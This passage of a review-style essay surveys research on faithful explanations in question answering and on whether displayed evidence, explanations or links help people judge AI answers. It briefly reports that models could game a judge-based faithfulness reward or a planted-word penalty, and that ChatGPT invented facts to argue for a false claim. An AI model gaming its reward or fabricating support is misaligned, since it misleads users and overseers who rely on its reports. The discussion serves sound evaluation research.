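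VERITAS shows that rewarding a model for using evidence can improve faithfulness without reducing accuracy, but the most accurate version was not the most faithful. When Xu and colleagues applied the reward from the start, faithfulness rose to 76.6%, while accuracy was 43.3%, about the same as without the reward. Introducing the reward only after the first pass through the training data gave the figures in the table, with accuracy 1.4 points higher and faithfulness 6.9 points lower. Xu and colleagues suggest that an early reward stops the model from exploring different ways to solve the problem.

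In both studies, the judge that gave the rewards during training also produced the faithfulness scores. A model can therefore raise its score by learning to write what this judge accepts, although the judge's agreement with human ratings was about 90% or more. Because the judge is given only the text, it can be used to check whether the reasoning agrees with the cited passages, but not whether the model would have answered the same way without them. Liu and colleagues state that they do not claim their measure recovers the computation behind the answer.

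Khan and Bhuyan propose a reward that depends on behaviour instead. During training, a program would plant words from the model's answer in an uncited passage, run the model again, and penalise it if the citation moved. This would require few resources and no judge. But their test always puts the words at the end of the passage, so a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray words there, while still citing passages that did not influence its answers.

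## Do displayed facts help people judge answers?

A person who opens a cited page usually wants to know whether the answer is right, and the page can help with that even if the model never used it. Researchers can test this by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers, with or without supporting facts, and counting how often they accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is called over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-reliance.

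In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) ran such a test with a system that answers Google users' questions from Wikipedia. They picked questions so that the system was right half the time. Each worker judged 40 answers, earning 15 cents for accepting a right answer and losing 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

Workers who heard only the answer judged 57.2% of the answers correctly. Adding the system's confidence raised this to 68.1%, and adding the Wikipedia sentence that contained the answer raised it to 75.6%. Workers who read a whole paragraph on a screen did best, at 77.6%. They accepted 30% of the wrong answers, compared with 40% for workers who heard the answer and the confidence score.

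The gain is large, and with 75 workers per condition it is unlikely to be chance. But González and colleagues removed questions that the system answered correctly with a passage that didn't justify the answer, which makes the passages look more helpful. They also tested confidence scores only in speech, so part of the paragraph's advantage may come from reading instead of listening.

Most of the remaining mistakes involved plausible evidence that did not answer the question. Asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua and showed a sentence describing him as a Portuguese priest and friar. About a third of the mistakes came from words shared by the question and the evidence. Asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the system answered 30 and showed evidence that 30 teams play in the National League and American League, with 15 in each.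 That evidence contains the right answer, 15, but many workers stopped at the words that matched the question, much as BERT seems to do.

### Good scores for useless explanations

Developers rarely test their systems on people. For HotpotQA, they usually report F1 scores for a model's answers and for the supporting facts it selects. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, show how these scores can be misleading. In one example, a model answers correctly and displays two facts, only one of which crowd workers had marked as supporting. Its answer F1 is 1 and its explanation F1 is 0.5, but it left out the marked fact that contains the answer, so a user can't check the answer.

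The scores can also penalise a helpful explanation. If a model answers wrongly and displays the sentence that misled it, a user may spot the mistake, yet both scores can be zero. Schuff and colleagues therefore propose two scores that do not use human marks:

FARM(k) = c_rel(k) / (1 + c_irr(k))

LocA = I / (A + O)

For FARM, a tester removes up to k of the displayed facts and records the share of answers that change, c_rel. c_irr is the share that change when the tester removes facts the model did not display. LocA counts how many of the A answers are inside the displayed facts (I) and how many are outside them (O). Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

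They also built a model called Select & Forget, which predicts which sentences are relevant and sets the vectors of all the others to zero before it chooses an answer. A second version keeps the original design and adds a penalty during training:

penalty = pₐ(1 − pₑ)c₁ + (1 − pₐ)(pₑc₂ + (1 − pₑ)c₃)

Here pₐ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and pₑ measures the probability it gives to the marked facts. A correct answer with the marked facts carries no penalty. A developer can set c₂ high to discourage the model from displaying the correct answer's facts beside a wrong answer.

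| Model | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | FARM(4) | LocA | Answers outside displayed facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8 | 79.3 | 66.2 | 60.5 | 11.6 |
| Select & Forget | 60.0 | 80.1 | 75.5 | 70.6 | 1.5 |
| Original with penalty | 63.6 | 75.6 | 73.3 | 67.9 | 6.9 |

Select & Forget encodes the whole text before it selects facts to display, so its answers can still depend on sentences it doesn't display. Removing those sentences changed 13.9% of its answers, although removal can also change an answer by changing which sentences the model selects.

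Forty people then judged 25 answers each, from one of the three models or from the human annotations. Compared with the original model, people made about 9% more correct judgements with Select & Forget and 11% more with the penalty, and they accepted fewer wrong answers with both. Ranking the models by FARM(4) or LocA correctly predicted which would lead people to accept the fewest wrong answers. People accepted the most wrong answers from the model with the highest answer F1. A more ordinary score, the share of marked facts that a model displayed, ranked the models in the same order as people's correct judgements did.

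Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so any score had a one-in-six chance of matching a given ranking. With about ten people per model, the rankings themselves are uncertain. The study is a good reason to distrust F1 as a measure of usefulness, but it is too small to show that FARM or LocA should replace it.

### Evidence and arguments

Other kinds of explanation have done less well. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people to classify reviews as positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants got advice from a RoBERTa-based model that was about as accurate as they were. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words behind its answer highlighted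 reached 88%.

On the logic questions, written arguments for the model's answer made no significant difference either. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was right, so the gains from accepting right answers were roughly cancelled out by the losses from accepting wrong ones. Book reviews were a partial exception, perhaps because most people could see the model's mistakes there for themselves.

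González and colleagues suggest that their own result was better because a Wikipedia passage can give users information they did not have, whereas highlighting only marks words already in front of them.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared passages with explanations. Eighty people judged claims such as "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons", which is true. Some read ten Wikipedia passages, and others read a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages. The two groups were about equally accurate, at 73% with passages and 74% with explanations, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claim. People took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 minutes with passages.

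The averages hide a large difference, which appears when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict:

| What people read | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right (%) | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Passages | 79 | 54 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Explanations for both verdicts | 73 | 56 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |

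Adding the passages to the explanation did not significantly help. Asking ChatGPT to argue for both verdicts reduced over-reliance, but ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim. For example, it supported a false claim about a baseball manager by inventing his place in the all-time rankings.

If p is the share of claims on which the model is right, the table predicts these accuracies:

explanation: 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

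passages: 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

People are equally accurate with explanations and passages when p, the share of claims the model gets right, is about 0.70. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so people did slightly better with explanations, and a more accurate model would widen the gap if people behaved the same way. At p = 0.95, people would be right 84% of the time with explanations and 78% with passages, but 95% of the time if they accepted every verdict without reading anything. Checking such an accurate model is useful mainly for catching its rare mistakes, and explanations did the most harm when the model was wrong.

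Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, ran the experiment closest to the WorldTree setup. Each of the 162 participants judged 15 AI answers about research on threatened animals, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw the three paragraphs of an article that BM25 ranked as the best match for a field, such as "location of the study", and the AI's answer. Others saw the whole article or an AI-written explanation.

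The last two columns are estimates from the average accuracy and acceptance rates. If 30% of answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accept is ½ + (acceptance − accuracy) / 0.6.

| Supporting information | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 86 | 26 | 9 |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83 | 19 | 16 |
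| Written explanation | 25 | 81 | 60 | 2 |

Overall accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but people missed far more errors with the written explanations. With the paragraphs, they rejected more right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm the answer.

However, the explanations had an unfair disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a second AI would check each answer, but they had prompted it to justify the answer. Its explanations sometimes disputed the answer anyway. An AI prompted to look for errors might have helped people more.

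### Links that nobody opens

Chatbots often provide links instead of the evidence itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people answers with or without an explanation and with or without three links. The table shows how often people agreed with the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers (%) | Agreed with wrong answers (%) |
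|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Links | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Agreement with wrong answers was high because the study used questions that most people get wrong without help. Links alone made people agree more with correct answers and less with wrong ones. Explanations made people agree more with both, though people did better when a wrong explanation contradicted itself. One such explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as about 430 million.

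People clicked a link for only 22% to 28% of the answers that included links. In the experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants asked their own questions and checked the citations for fewer than 10% of the cited answers. Citations still raised their trust, even when the links were taken at random from other people's questions. Relevant links raised it more.

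In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tracked the pages that 199 people visited while answering six questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. The chatbot gave links with its answers, but these accounted for only 1% of visits to pages other than AI tools. Some participants always checked and others never did, and this depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the answer. Consulting another AI tool was associated with higher accuracy, while ordinary web search was not. But web search was at a disadvantage, because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which web sources conflict and took the wrong options from misleading search results.

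People also skip checks when the source is long. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, a 2026 experiment on questions about videos, up to 51.3% of participants accepted a false answer without checking the video. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tested three ways to reduce over-reliance with 400 people: a permanent warning, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. All three reduced over-reliance in some settings, but they generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI.

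A short passage beside the answer avoids part of this problem, because the user does not have to open anything to read it.

### Explanations as a way to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. Its main example is a program that judges whether a maze has a route to the exit. A user who sees only "yes" must trust the program or solve the maze, but a user who sees the route can check it in seconds. Similarly, a sentence from a trusted source stating that Einstein was born in Ulm lets a user verify an answer about his birthplace. Highlighted praise in a film review is not enough to verify that the review is positive, because the reviewer may condemn the film later in the review.

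When people can recognise every right answer from the AI and solve the remaining problems themselves, their combined accuracy is:

a + (1 − a)h

Here a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy without the AI. Even an AI that is right only 10% of the time would raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%.

Fok and Weld list 29 earlier tests. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's confidence score was enough without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. One of the five tests, from González and colleagues, used a system that was easy to beat because it was right only half of the time. Si and colleagues' later result also fits the pattern less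 well. Their passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, yet people who read them were less accurate than ChatGPT alone, so they evidently couldn't always use the evidence they had.

If Fok and Weld are right, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. Whatever led BERT to choose that answer, the fact about friction and temperature helps a pupil confirm the answer about the two sticks, as long as the fact is true, the pupil can understand it, and it settles the question.

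Many true facts do not show which answer is correct. For example, a true statement about friction accompanied the wrong answer about Jeannie's soccer ball. Fok and Weld describe a similar problem in a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. A route to the recommended exit does not show that the others are farther away, so Fok and Weld expect that users would need the shortest route to each exit.

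A more basic limit of verification is that it applies only to the answer someone checks. A pupil who confirms the answer about the sticks learns almost nothing about whether BERT will get the next question right. A teacher who checks 100 randomly chosen answers and finds no mistakes learns more, since the error rate on questions of the same kind is probably below 3%. But a model that matches words could pass that test and then fail on questions where a wrong option has the matching words. A faithful explanation could reveal this reliance on word matching before such questions come up. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may, over time, help people learn what an AI can do, and may be better suited to debugging and auditing a model than to judging its individual answers.
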